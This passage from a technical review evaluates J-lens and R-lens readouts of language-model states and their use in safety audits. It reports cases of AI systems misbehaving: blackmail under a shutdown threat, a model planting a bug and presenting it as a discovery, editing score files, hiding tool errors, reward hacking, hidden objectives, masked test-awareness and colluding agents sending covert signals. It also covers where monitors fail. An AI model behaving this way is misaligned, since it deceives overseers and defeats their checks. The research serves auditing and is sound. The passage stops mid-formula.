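A readout multiplies the later layers' slopes by the state, which would be exact if those layers were a straight line through zero but can be badly wrong because they aren't. For example, one common function in the small networks inside each layer multiplies its input x by a number s(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −2, s(x) is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The slope there is −0.09, because s(x) changes with x, so slope times input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens treats s(x) as a constant, so it multiplies −2 by 0.12 and gets the true output, −0.24.

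The R-lens makes two similar changes elsewhere. Layers also multiply pairs of numbers, such as 3 × 2 = 6. The slopes here are 2 and 3, so slope times input assigns 6 to each number, or 12 in total. The R-lens halves each share to 3, so that the total matches the product. It also keeps the divisor in each normalisation fixed. With ordinary slopes, the part of the signal that points along the state disappears, because making the whole state longer has no effect on the normalised vector.

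*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* compares the R-lens and the J-lens on five kinds of prompts, including two-step questions, misspelled words and rhymes. The score is how often the intermediate concept reaches the top ten, averaged over layers. The R-lens scored higher on all but the smallest models. At the misspelling "aganst", it ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed the word at that position.

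On 30 two-step questions, the team also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more on nearly all models. This result matters more because it suggests that the R-lens finds directions the model relies on, and doesn't just produce tidier lists.

For two of the mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the team tried several versions of the R-lens and kept the one that gave the best readings. One of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the largest gain of any model. Choosing a version on one set of prompts and scoring it on another would show how much of that gain comes from the selection. The R-lens probably does read early layers better, because most of the dense models, which use all their weights for every token, also improved with a single fixed recipe.

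### Is the first third of the network empty?

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the J-lens's noisy readouts in roughly the first third of the network. Early layers may still be parsing the text and not yet contain anything the model could name. Or they may contain nameable concepts in a form that the J-lens can't read, because it uses average slopes between each layer and the final one, which is far from the early layers. The geometry of the J-lens vectors also sets the early layers apart as a block, but either explanation would predict this. The number of blocks also depends on the lens. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the R-lens vectors form two or three blocks and the J-lens vectors form four or five.

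Calling the early layers "empty" is too strong even for the J-lens. In the experiment that mixed two countries' starting vectors, an unmixed country began to appear in the J-lens after a few layers, while an evenly mixed one appeared only around 38% of the way through the model.

The post on the R-lens argues from its readouts that the idea that early layers have nothing to name is "clearly false". The readouts do show some readable content in those layers, but some of it may not come from reasoning. For example, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, but the starting vector for "sushi" may already point partly towards Japan, whatever the question. "Basketball" at "Jordan" is better evidence of reasoning, because the model should have to combine the surname with "Michael". A good control would be a sentence about the River Jordan, where "basketball" shouldn't appear.

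To estimate how early a lens could succeed, the team trained linear probes to distinguish ten concepts of one kind, such as ten famous athletes. Compared with the J-lens, the R-lens found concepts at layers closer to where the probes first reached 99% accuracy. But a probe can distinguish ten athletes by their names, without any information about their sports. The ablation results don't isolate the early layers either, because the early condition covered the first half of the network, including layers the J-lens can read.

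A more decisive experiment would swap intermediate concepts only in the first third of the layers, once with R-lens vectors and once with J-lens vectors. If only the R-lens swaps changed the answers to match the new concepts, the J-lens would be missing concepts that the model already uses in those layers. If both failed, the result would be inconclusive, because later layers can recompute the original concept from the prompt.

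### Models that loop or reason without words

Some models reuse the same layers several times. For these models, the choice of lens can decide whether a state looks meaningful. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn, the small model on which most swaps failed. Huginn has two opening blocks, four blocks that it repeats, and two closing blocks that prepare the output. The researchers gave it simple arithmetic with 16 repetitions and read its states with the logit lens and the coda lens, which runs the state through the two closing blocks before the unembedding.

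After the fourth repeated block, the logit lens showed "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens showed the digits 6, 5 and 1 for the same state. After the first repeated block, the logit lens showed mostly digits, while the coda lens showed general words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block's output has an unusual form because it has to work as input to both the next repetition and the closing blocks. The digits from the coda lens still need checking, because the lens's two blocks can do some arithmetic themselves.

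Lu and colleagues then traced the intermediate result and the final answer through the repetitions, reading only at the blocks where each lens gave sensible numbers. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen in the list before the answer did. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, both rose together in the early repetitions. This is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out such reasoning. A better test than trying a third lens would be to change the state at the suspected step and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

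A latent reasoning model feeds its last hidden state straight back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model writes each reasoning step as tokens and reads them back. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), which studies the latent reasoning models Coconut and CODI, explains that such designs bypass the vocabulary between steps. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Coconut's training replaces written steps with hidden ones in stages. CODI is trained to match a model that writes out its steps, and it passes each hidden state through a small extra network before feeding it back in. A lens on CODI's last layer therefore reads a different vector from the one the next step receives.

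These designs don't require an intermediate step to resemble a word. Nanda expects that after a lot of training on hidden reasoning, representations may drift far from directions that correspond to human language. One control is to use a task where every correct intermediate value is known. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a chain of polynomial calculations and measures how much probability the logit lens gives to each correct value. Values that emerge gradually are consistent with step-by-step calculation, and an unusually early answer suggests a shortcut. If no correct value appears, the lens can't show whether the model skipped the step or stored it in another form.

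### Words that nobody can interpret

Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues say that this isn't typical, but they haven't measured how often it happens. They don't know whether the strange tokens are noise from the averaging, signs of concepts without a single-token name, or real content that readers fail to recognise.

Nanda's team found a possible case of unrecognised content in Qwen 3.6 27B. Four Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence" kept appearing after ambiguous text. For example, they appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", where there was reason to think the text was a poem, and "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. An English-speaking reader might well have dismissed the Chinese tokens as junk.

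The team then steered the model away from these tokens. The model normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but under steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. Steering away from these tokens reduced the model's recognition of such contexts more than steering with the comparison directions did. Nanda calls the results preliminary. He selected the sample answers by hand, removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and strong steering can simply damage a model.

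The same uncertainty affects the claim that the R-lens shows fewer "trash tokens", since someone has to decide what counts as trash. The post counts the Chinese word for "locking" as trash but treats the Chinese for "what is this" as a meaningful sign of reasoning. A useful control is to guess a token's meaning from some of the texts where it ranks highly, then predict where it will appear in new ones. The predictions should succeed for tokens that reflect real content, even if they look odd, but not for noise.

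### How far down to read, and where

Many displays show only the top word in each cell. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information the model uses later may not appear as a top-ranked token. Reading more words reduces this problem but gives irrelevant words more chances to appear. Gurnee and colleagues use different cut-offs in different experiments: the top word for a topic the model has to think about, the top three for line widths, the top ten for grammatical properties and the top 25 for word lists. Each choice may be sensible, but a property counted as absent from the top ten could be ranked eleventh. Reporting the rank, or the result at several cut-offs, would show whether a finding depends on the cut-off.

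The same problem arises with layers and positions. Reading a 20-token prompt at 25 layers produces 500 top-ten lists, which give a reader 5,000 entries to search for something interesting. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about a topic while copying a sentence, they counted a success if the topic ranked first at any layer and position. This rule is lenient, but they also applied it to runs without the instruction, where the topic almost never appeared. Those runs are the right control because they give the topic just as many chances to appear by accident.

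Researchers can also choose the layers before they see any results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) looks for signs that a specially trained model suspects it is being tested by comparing a list of words about testing with a control list. It takes its layers from the 38–92% band that Anthropic reported, which prevents anyone from picking the layer that best fits the labels. But the band comes from a different model and may not suit this one. Choosing layers on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half would avoid both problems.

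### Stories from a few words

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted. The J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". The last three words could just as well reflect the prompt's mention of introspection as the model reflecting on its own nature. One test would be to ask the model to count while thinking about a fictional character who introspects. If the same words appeared, they would be poor evidence that the model was reflecting on itself.

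A single word can also have several meanings. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding, so a readout looks the same whether the model represents an insect or a software fault. A decomposition by He and colleagues can help tell such meanings apart. In Qwen3.5-2B, they picked eight readout features for each meaning of 20 ambiguous words and used them to identify the intended meaning in new sentences. This worked about 90% of the time, compared with 41% when they chose the features using shuffled labels.

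Choosing the relevant words in advance makes it harder to invent an interpretation that fits the readout. In *U-Space* (2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty with words for doubt and certainty from existing word lists. They subtract the certainty directions from the doubt directions, which removes much of what the two share, such as the general topic of confidence. When they steer the model along the resulting directions, it becomes hesitant even on simple questions, which makes it less likely that the words matched its uncertainty by coincidence.

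Nanda recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses and considers it less useful for confirming them. A blind test would help with confirmation. Someone who hasn't seen the prompts could try to match several readouts to a list of possible situations. If they can't do better than chance, the original interpretation probably came from the prompt and the reader's expectations.

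## What readouts have found in safety audits

Before releasing a model, developers audit it by putting it in staged situations where it could deceive or harm someone. The model's output alone can mislead them if it behaves well because it has noticed the staging, or if it deceives a user without writing anything that reveals the deception. In several audits, readouts showed concepts that the model never mentioned. Readouts did less well in tests of whether they could distinguish suspicious cases from innocent ones.

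### A blackmail scenario

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens shows "leverage" and "scandal" as the model reads about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it reads about the shutdown. Just before the model's turn to respond, the lens shows "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

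These words don't reveal a plan, because a model that is about to refuse also has to recognise the opportunity for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in 180 normal runs.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To find out whether recognising the test kept the model from blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues first drew up a list of test-related words. They looked at all tokens that reached the lens's top 20 at some layer and position in six versions of the prompt, and kept the 28 that they judged to refer unambiguously to an artificial situation, such as "mock", "benchmark" and "simulation". They then removed these tokens' directions at every position throughout the middle band of layers, and ran each prompt 30 times:

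| | Normal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic had earlier inhibited representations of evaluation awareness in the same model, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

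Nanda is hesitant about this result because the ablation may simply stop the model from writing certain words. A model that can't write "this is a test" in its reasoning may be less likely to act on the thought, whatever it represents internally. He still expects some real effect, since the normal model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the ablated model's rate, we would expect about four attempts.

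Removing 28 directions everywhere might also impair the model's judgement in general. Removing 28 unrelated directions would test this. A different experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some idea of the risk. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. This made the model more honest even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its readouts. The researchers then removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse:

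| Test | Original | Original, ablated | Trained | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting honestly on a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Resisting instructions to deceive users | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation undid most of the training's benefit without affecting the original model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. On the second test, the ablation also made the original model worse. That model may have lost ethical concepts it was already using, or it may have suffered some general damage.

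In the blackmail scenario, the model still declined in 167 of the 180 ablated runs, typically reasoning that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation. Awareness of the test therefore seems to be one reason for its good behaviour, though not the main one.

### Explaining odd behaviour

Readouts can also suggest why a model did something strange. In an audit of Opus 4.5, another model played the user and told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. Opus 4.5 chose interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported invented research progress instead.

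Within the fabricated results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate it, so the model had probably taken the results for an attack. When the user asked whether it had seen them, the lens showed "honest" and "disclosure". Nanda found this case very impressive because he wouldn't have thought of a prompt injection when he first read the transcript. The hypothesis explains why the model left out the results, but not why it made up others. One could test it by removing the "injection" and "fake" directions and checking whether the model then discussed what it had found.

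Gurnee and colleagues also examined four cases of misconduct from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug, so it added one and presented it as a discovery | "panic", then "fake" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
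| Had another agent approve its action, then treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. In the third, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer, so it can't have referred to the later cover-up. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An auditor could easily have mistaken the word for evidence of deceptive intent.

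The researchers already knew about the misconduct in these transcripts. Anyone using the same words as an alarm would also need to know how often they appear when a model is behaving well. Nanda suspects there would be many false positives.

### Two models trained to misbehave

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unwanted trait, so they know what an audit should find. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on two model organisms.

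The first model had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Its developers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. During that training it learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. The developers then gave it safety training, which only partly fixed the problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none of them.

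The researchers used 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test the code had to pass. The researchers made each response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the readout's top ten in the middle layers. For a request to write a credit-card number validator, the baseline's readout showed "code" and "request", while the readouts of the three trained versions showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 prompts, these words were common in the trained versions and almost absent in the baseline. The signal was weaker over the first 20 tokens of responses the models wrote freely.

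However, the words were already common after the first stage, before the reinforcement learning that taught the model to cheat. The readout may therefore reflect what the model had read about cheating rather than an intention to cheat. Nanda isn't particularly impressed by this result because he suspects that broad misalignment of this kind has a prominent direction that is easy to detect anyway.

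The second model organism had a hidden objective. Its developers trained it to believe that reward models, which score responses during training, have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues gave it neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts where a bias applied (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), and questions about itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared in the top 25 at the start of the response.

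Both words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often where a bias applied. Neither appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the misaligned model at the same positions, so detecting them here depended on the J-lens's correction.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a much smaller difference between the two lenses on Minerva-7B, when looking for tokens that the model represents internally but suppresses in its output. In the middle band, the J-lens found such tokens for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21.

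### Why implanted traits may be easier to find

Nanda was very impressed that the lens could reveal a hidden objective that had taken many researchers a while to uncover. But he isn't sure the result would generalise to ordinary models, because fine-tuning a model organism on a narrow subject can make it represent that subject constantly. The readouts on neutral prompts fit this explanation well. Neither "reward" nor "bias" helps to multiply 17 by 23, so they may appear there as a general after-effect of the training.

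A trait that ordinary training produces by accident may have no concentrated source, and may be active only in the few situations where it matters. If it appeared on one prompt in a thousand, an auditor who tried 40 ordinary prompts would have a 96% chance of missing it.

Knowing which words to look for also helped Gurnee and colleagues. Most of the hidden-objective model's top tokens were ordinary ones for the start of a response, such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot". An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among them. Comparing the readouts with a clean baseline's would make the two words stand out, but if a trait arose naturally, there may be no version of the model without it.

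### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

Auditors usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. This count can fall while awareness rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Donnelly and colleagues, cites a comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned them spontaneously 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

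Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to build a simple detector for unspoken awareness. It takes the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the middle layers and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "guitar". They compared it with a natural language autoencoder, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness. The detector had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position would score higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

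An AUC of 0.853 is good, but not enough to find such rare cases automatically. At that AUC, a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions could also pick out roughly 25% of the others, producing about 158 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones. The autoencoder's flags may also be wrong, so the AUC measures agreement between two imperfect tools.

In checks that don't depend on those flags, the detector seems to track how artificial a situation looks, at least on average. When researchers rewrote the prompts from 11 sets of evaluations to look more like real use, the detector's average score fell on all 11, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Twelve of 16 evaluations also scored higher than real coding sessions at Anthropic.

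Donnelly and colleagues tested whether readouts can identify awareness in individual cases. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. The symbol served as a label for that belief. On most sets of prompts, the model used the symbol much more often when it was told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated, and it used the symbol in less than 1% of answers when it was told that it was not.

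They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's state just before it began reasoning. For the J-lens, they tried 22 scores based on groups of words about evaluation and deployment. They also tested ten linear probes and several ways of questioning an activation oracle. These are the AUCs of the best J-lens score and of a score modelled on Anthropic's detector:

| Prompts | Best J-lens score | Anthropic's readout |
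|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The J-lens, with a median of 0.717, did slightly better than the best probe (0.661) and the best oracle reading (0.632), but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The 0.717 is probably optimistic because it comes from the best of 22 scores on the same prompts. The BBH result is also hard to interpret, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the J-lens median falls to 0.657.

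Some of the errors may come from the label. In agentic tasks, the model rarely wrote the symbol even when told that it was being evaluated, so a missing symbol doesn't always mean missing awareness. It also wrote the symbol mainly for questions that looked like exam questions, using it for 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. Words like "fictional" may suit a staged blackmail plot better than an exam. And if a model recognises a test only halfway through its reasoning, a lens can't find that recognition at the start.

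### Agents that collude

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, looked for secret cooperation between copies of the same model. In each scenario, four agents work on a task, and in some runs two of them have private instructions to work against it together. They took readouts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash just before each agent replied, and compared each colluder with the same agent under honest instructions. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the readout's top ten at one or more middle layers in 86 of 100 colluders and 33 of 100 honest counterparts.

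This difference is large, but the study's design made a large difference more likely. The researchers chose the words from those that were unusually common in the colluders' readouts, so the difference might be smaller on new scenarios. The colluders had also just read instructions to collude, which could put such words in their readouts regardless of what they intended. The remorse words separated the groups best, at 51 to 3, but they include "apologize" and the Chinese for "sorry", which at the start of a reply could reflect a refusal that the model was considering.

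*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether the J-lens readout tracks the truth about a customer or only the instruction to deceive. It gives a model 16 pairs of customer records, in which one customer is entitled to something and the other isn't, and compares how strongly the J-lens favours "yes" over "no" for the two customers under the same deceptive instructions.

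Molinari and Bettineschi found stronger evidence in a card game. One agent used innocent-looking remarks to secretly tell another whether the card count was negative, neutral or "hot". They swapped the directions for "Negative" and "HOT" in the receiver at every position except the last one, where it gave its answer. The receiver then read 30% of the negative hands as hot, compared with 2% normally. At 1.25 times the strength, the figure rose to 57%. Swapping random pairs of words at that strength had no such effect. The receiver seems to use these directions to decode the message.

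They also developed a detector, J-PACT, that needs no list of suspicious words. It breaks each agent's state down into J-lens vectors and looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest. If two of four agents each devote 10% of their J-space component to a concept and the other two devote none, the pair scores 0.10 for that concept. If all four devote 10%, every pair scores 0, because a concept that all the agents share probably comes from the task.

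The table compares J-PACT with a probe trained on labelled collusion and with a fixed list of 18 words such as "fraud" and "secretly". The figures are average AUCs over four open models:

| Detector | Agents with similar roles | Agents with different roles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 |
| Word list | 0.745 | 0.652 |

J-PACT works well without labels when honest agents have similar roles. When their roles differ, honest pairs also share concepts that the other agents lack, and J-PACT does little better than guessing. J-PACT also had only one observation per agent in these scenarios, and it generally improves with more.

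The word list's performance varied widely between models, which its average doesn't show. For agents with similar roles, its AUC was 0.984 on Llama-3.3-70B but 0.395 on GPT-OSS-20B, where honest runs scored as more suspicious than collusive ones. A list that works on one model therefore needs to be retested on others.

### Where the readouts helped less

A real audit requires interpreting thousands of readouts, and Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an AI investigator could do this. They gave Opus 4.6 six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking, and let it request a readout at any position. A judge model scored its answers and evidence out of ten. On four of the six transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder. It generally did somewhat better with the J-lens than with an SAE.

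The J-lens did worse on the other two cases. One was the earlier case in which a formula rewarded even numbers and the model answered 42. The investigator had to decide whether the model knew that it had met a hidden goal and suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator found "suggestive but far from conclusive". The J-lens scored 4.5, compared with 10 for the autoencoder.

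In the other transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the answer key, the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no specifically Russian tokens at those positions, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost points.

The answer key may be wrong, because it came from an earlier study that used autoencoders, whose descriptions often contain invented details. The comparison also tested the J-lens at only one layer, so the words it missed might have appeared at another. A fairer test would use facts about the model's reasoning that researchers had established by intervention.

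A readout can also find nothing because what the auditor is looking for isn't there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the J-lens to check whether a model that goes along with a false statement in its prompt privately disbelieves it. Readouts of words related to falsity showed no sign of disbelief. This is consistent with the model having accepted the statement, but it is weak evidence without a test showing that the lens would have revealed disbelief.

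### How much weight auditors should give a readout

Developers have started to use a model's internals to check their own audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of model internals in a section on how reliable its alignment assessment is. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, tools that don't rely on written reasoning become more valuable.

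Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens could be highly useful for flagging transcripts for review, since it takes little compute and people can read its output directly. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, because automatic computation can bypass it and a plan may involve a concept that has no single-token name.

Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful for generating hypotheses, despite its misses and false positives. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though he says the same of almost every existing interpretability method. If it showed signs of evaluation awareness that a model hadn't mentioned, he would be moderately more confident that the model was aware of being evaluated. His view seems about right given the results so far. The lens provided a valuable suggestion in the prompt-injection case, but the tests on Qwen3.5-27B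 found the same kind of reading unreliable for judging a single case.

In *No Space Like J-Space*, the blogger thezvi values the lens as one of several layers of defence because it makes problems harder to miss. He also quotes a critic, antra, who points out that some dispositions slightly change the probabilities of thousands of tokens without strongly favouring any of them. Writing style is one example, and the model's engagement with a task may be another. Such dispositions would never rank high in a readout, even if they affected everything the model wrote. Antra adds that Anthropic fitted its lens on 128-token sequences, so it can't capture effects that only appear over longer text, although auditors apply it to transcripts thousands of tokens long.

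## How to measure coverage and reliability

Before relying on a lens, an auditor needs to know how often it misses what a model is doing and how often it raises a false alarm. The results so far don't give general figures for either, because they come from different models, tasks and scoring rules. An auditor can still measure both for one model and one purpose with a series of tests.

### Deciding what to cover

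Coverage is a share of something, so the auditor has to decide of what. Results for Anthropic's models show how much this matters:

| Share of | How to measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the states | Rebuild each state from a few J-lens vectors | At most 10% more than with random directions |
| Known intermediate concepts | Check whether each one reaches the top of the list | Depends heavily on the task |
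| Tasks | Remove the readable part and test the model again | 7 of 14 tasks badly affected |
| Safety-relevant reasoning | No established method | Unknown |

None of these figures can replace another. Auditors care most about the last one, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves it to future work, so auditors have to estimate it indirectly.

Two measures that sound alike can give different results. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares a concept's rank in the J-lens readout with the amount of its vector in a sparse decomposition of the same state. The correlation between them was only 0.24, and the amount was exactly zero in 90.9% of the states. "The lens found the concept" could therefore mean either that the concept ranked high in the readout or that its vector appeared in the decomposition.

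The auditor should write down the scoring rule before seeing any results. It has to specify the lens and the texts used to fit it, the layers and positions to read, the length of the list, and the words that count as a hit.

### Recall on cases with a known answer

Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds:

recall = cases where the concept is present and the readout shows it / all cases where the concept is present

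The pass@k scores from the lens comparison measure recall for a readout list of length k. To measure recall on a new model, the auditor collects questions that need a known intermediate concept, keeps those that the model answers correctly, and counts how often the concept appears in the readout. If the needed concept, such as "spider", appears for 40 of 50 questions, recall is 80%.

The other ten aren't necessarily failures of the lens. The model may have reached the answer without the expected step, for example by adding "France" to "capital city" instead of looking up the capital of France. One way to check is to swap the concept using a vector built without the lens, as Anthropic did for its two-step questions. If the answer changes but the readout still doesn't show the concept, the lens has probably missed it.

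Recall on such questions will usually be higher than recall in an audit. Researchers tend to choose concepts with single-token names and short questions that clearly require those concepts. Dropping the questions the model gets wrong also removes cases where it represents the concept only weakly. An auditor who doesn't know to look for "spider" may miss it in eighth place, where a researcher checking for it would find it. A concealed aim could also be spread over many words, or work as a habit that involves no nameable concept.

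A blind test can measure part of this gap. People who don't know the expected word try to name the intermediate concept from the readouts, and how often they succeed is a better guide to what the lens would reveal in an investigation.

### False alarms on matched cases

A lens that always printed every word would have perfect recall, so recall needs a counterpart:

false-alarm rate = cases where the concept is absent but the readout shows it / all cases where the concept is absent

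The cases without the concept should otherwise resemble the cases with it as closely as possible. For the spider question, the auditor could replace "the animal that spins webs" with "the animal that makes honey" and check that "spider" disappears from the readout. For the blackmail scenario, the auditor could keep the emails about the affair but remove the plan to shut the model down. If "threat" and "survival" still appeared, they would be weak evidence of how the model reacts to the plan.

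A useless detector can look excellent if the prompts are poorly matched between classes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, the first word of a prompt was almost enough to predict its label.

Showing that a concept is absent is harder than showing that it is present. A model that considers deceiving a user and decides against it has represented deception, so "deceive" in its readout is correct. But if the readout is meant to detect deceptive behaviour, the word is a false alarm. An auditor therefore needs to say whether the false-alarm rate is measured against what the model represents or what it does. What it does is easier to check and usually more relevant to an audit.

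Many papers report only an AUC, which doesn't give a tool's recall or false-alarm rate at any particular threshold. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, one detector has an AUC of 0.81 on some of the images but catches only 12% of the generated ones at the default threshold. It misses the rest because it scores almost all images, real or generated, below that threshold. An auditor should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure recall and the false-alarm rate on another.

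### Ablations and swaps with fair controls

A lens can have high recall and few false alarms and still show concepts that the model never uses. Removing a concept tests whether the model needs it for the answer, and swapping it for another tests whether the new concept is enough to produce the answer it implies.

Both tests need a control, because any sufficiently large change to a state can disrupt the model. The usual control is a random direction, but removing one usually changes the state too little for a fair comparison. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction holds about 1/4,096 of the squared length on average. If the concept's direction holds 1%, removing it changes the state about six times as much. The experimenter should therefore scale the random change up to the same length as the concept change.

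A random direction is not enough as a control, because the model may be less sensitive to random directions than to meaningful ones. A second control should use another concept of the same kind, such as Brazil in a question about France. A third should apply the same intervention to a prompt where it should have no effect. In one such test, swapping France for China also changed answers about Germany. Experimenters who try several layers and strengths should choose among them using prompts that are not part of the final test.

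An ablation can miss a concept that the model has stored twice. A successful swap shows only that the inserted vector can drive the answer, not that the model normally gets its answer that way. Nadaf cites earlier work in which steering operated through "dormant pathways", unconnected to where the information appeared to be. Steering success and recall should therefore be measured separately.

### Agreement across lenses, texts and layers

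A result that appears with only one lens may reflect the lens rather than the model. To check, the auditor can repeat the reading with a second lens, with the same lens refitted on different texts, and at neighbouring layers chosen in advance. Comparing two lenses fitted on separate samples of the same kind of text, such as the same-language lenses for Ministral, shows how much disagreement to expect by chance.

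Comparisons between layers should use ranks, because the size of a state or of a lens matrix can be arbitrary. *Gathered, Not Admitted* gives the reason. For any positive numbers a_ℓ, one for each layer, there is another network that computes exactly the same function but whose state at layer ℓ is a_ℓ times as long. Its lens matrix is

new J_ℓ = (a_final / a_ℓ) × old J_ℓ

where a_final belongs to the layer that the lens targets. If the states at layer 20 double in length while the final ones stay the same, the matrix for layer 20 halves. The product of matrix and state is unchanged, and so is the ranked list. A claim that layer 20 "matters more" because its matrix is larger would therefore be true of one network and false of another that behaves identically.

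Agreement between lenses can't rule out errors they share. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all use the model's unembedding matrix, so all three can miss concepts that have no token, and can favour tokens whose rows in that matrix are long. When the lenses disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Gain over reading the transcript

Suppose a reader who sees both transcripts and readouts catches 60% of concealed aims. If the same reader catches 55% from the transcripts alone, with the same false-alarm rate, the readouts add only five percentage points. An audit tool should be judged by this gain, because auditors have the transcripts anyway.

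A still simpler baseline is to count the suspicious words in the transcript. If "fraud" is in the prompt, finding it in the readout adds little. The auditor can also give some readers the readouts from a different transcript. If those readers report as many suspicions as readers with the correct readouts, they are responding to how a readout looks rather than to what it contains.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call the underlying problem the elicitation confounder: a tool that reads a model's internals may seem to work when its user could have learned the same thing by questioning the model. They also prove a limit on the possible gain. If the best possible predictor of a model's yes-or-no decisions also receives the tool's output, its accuracy can rise by at most

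√(I / 2)

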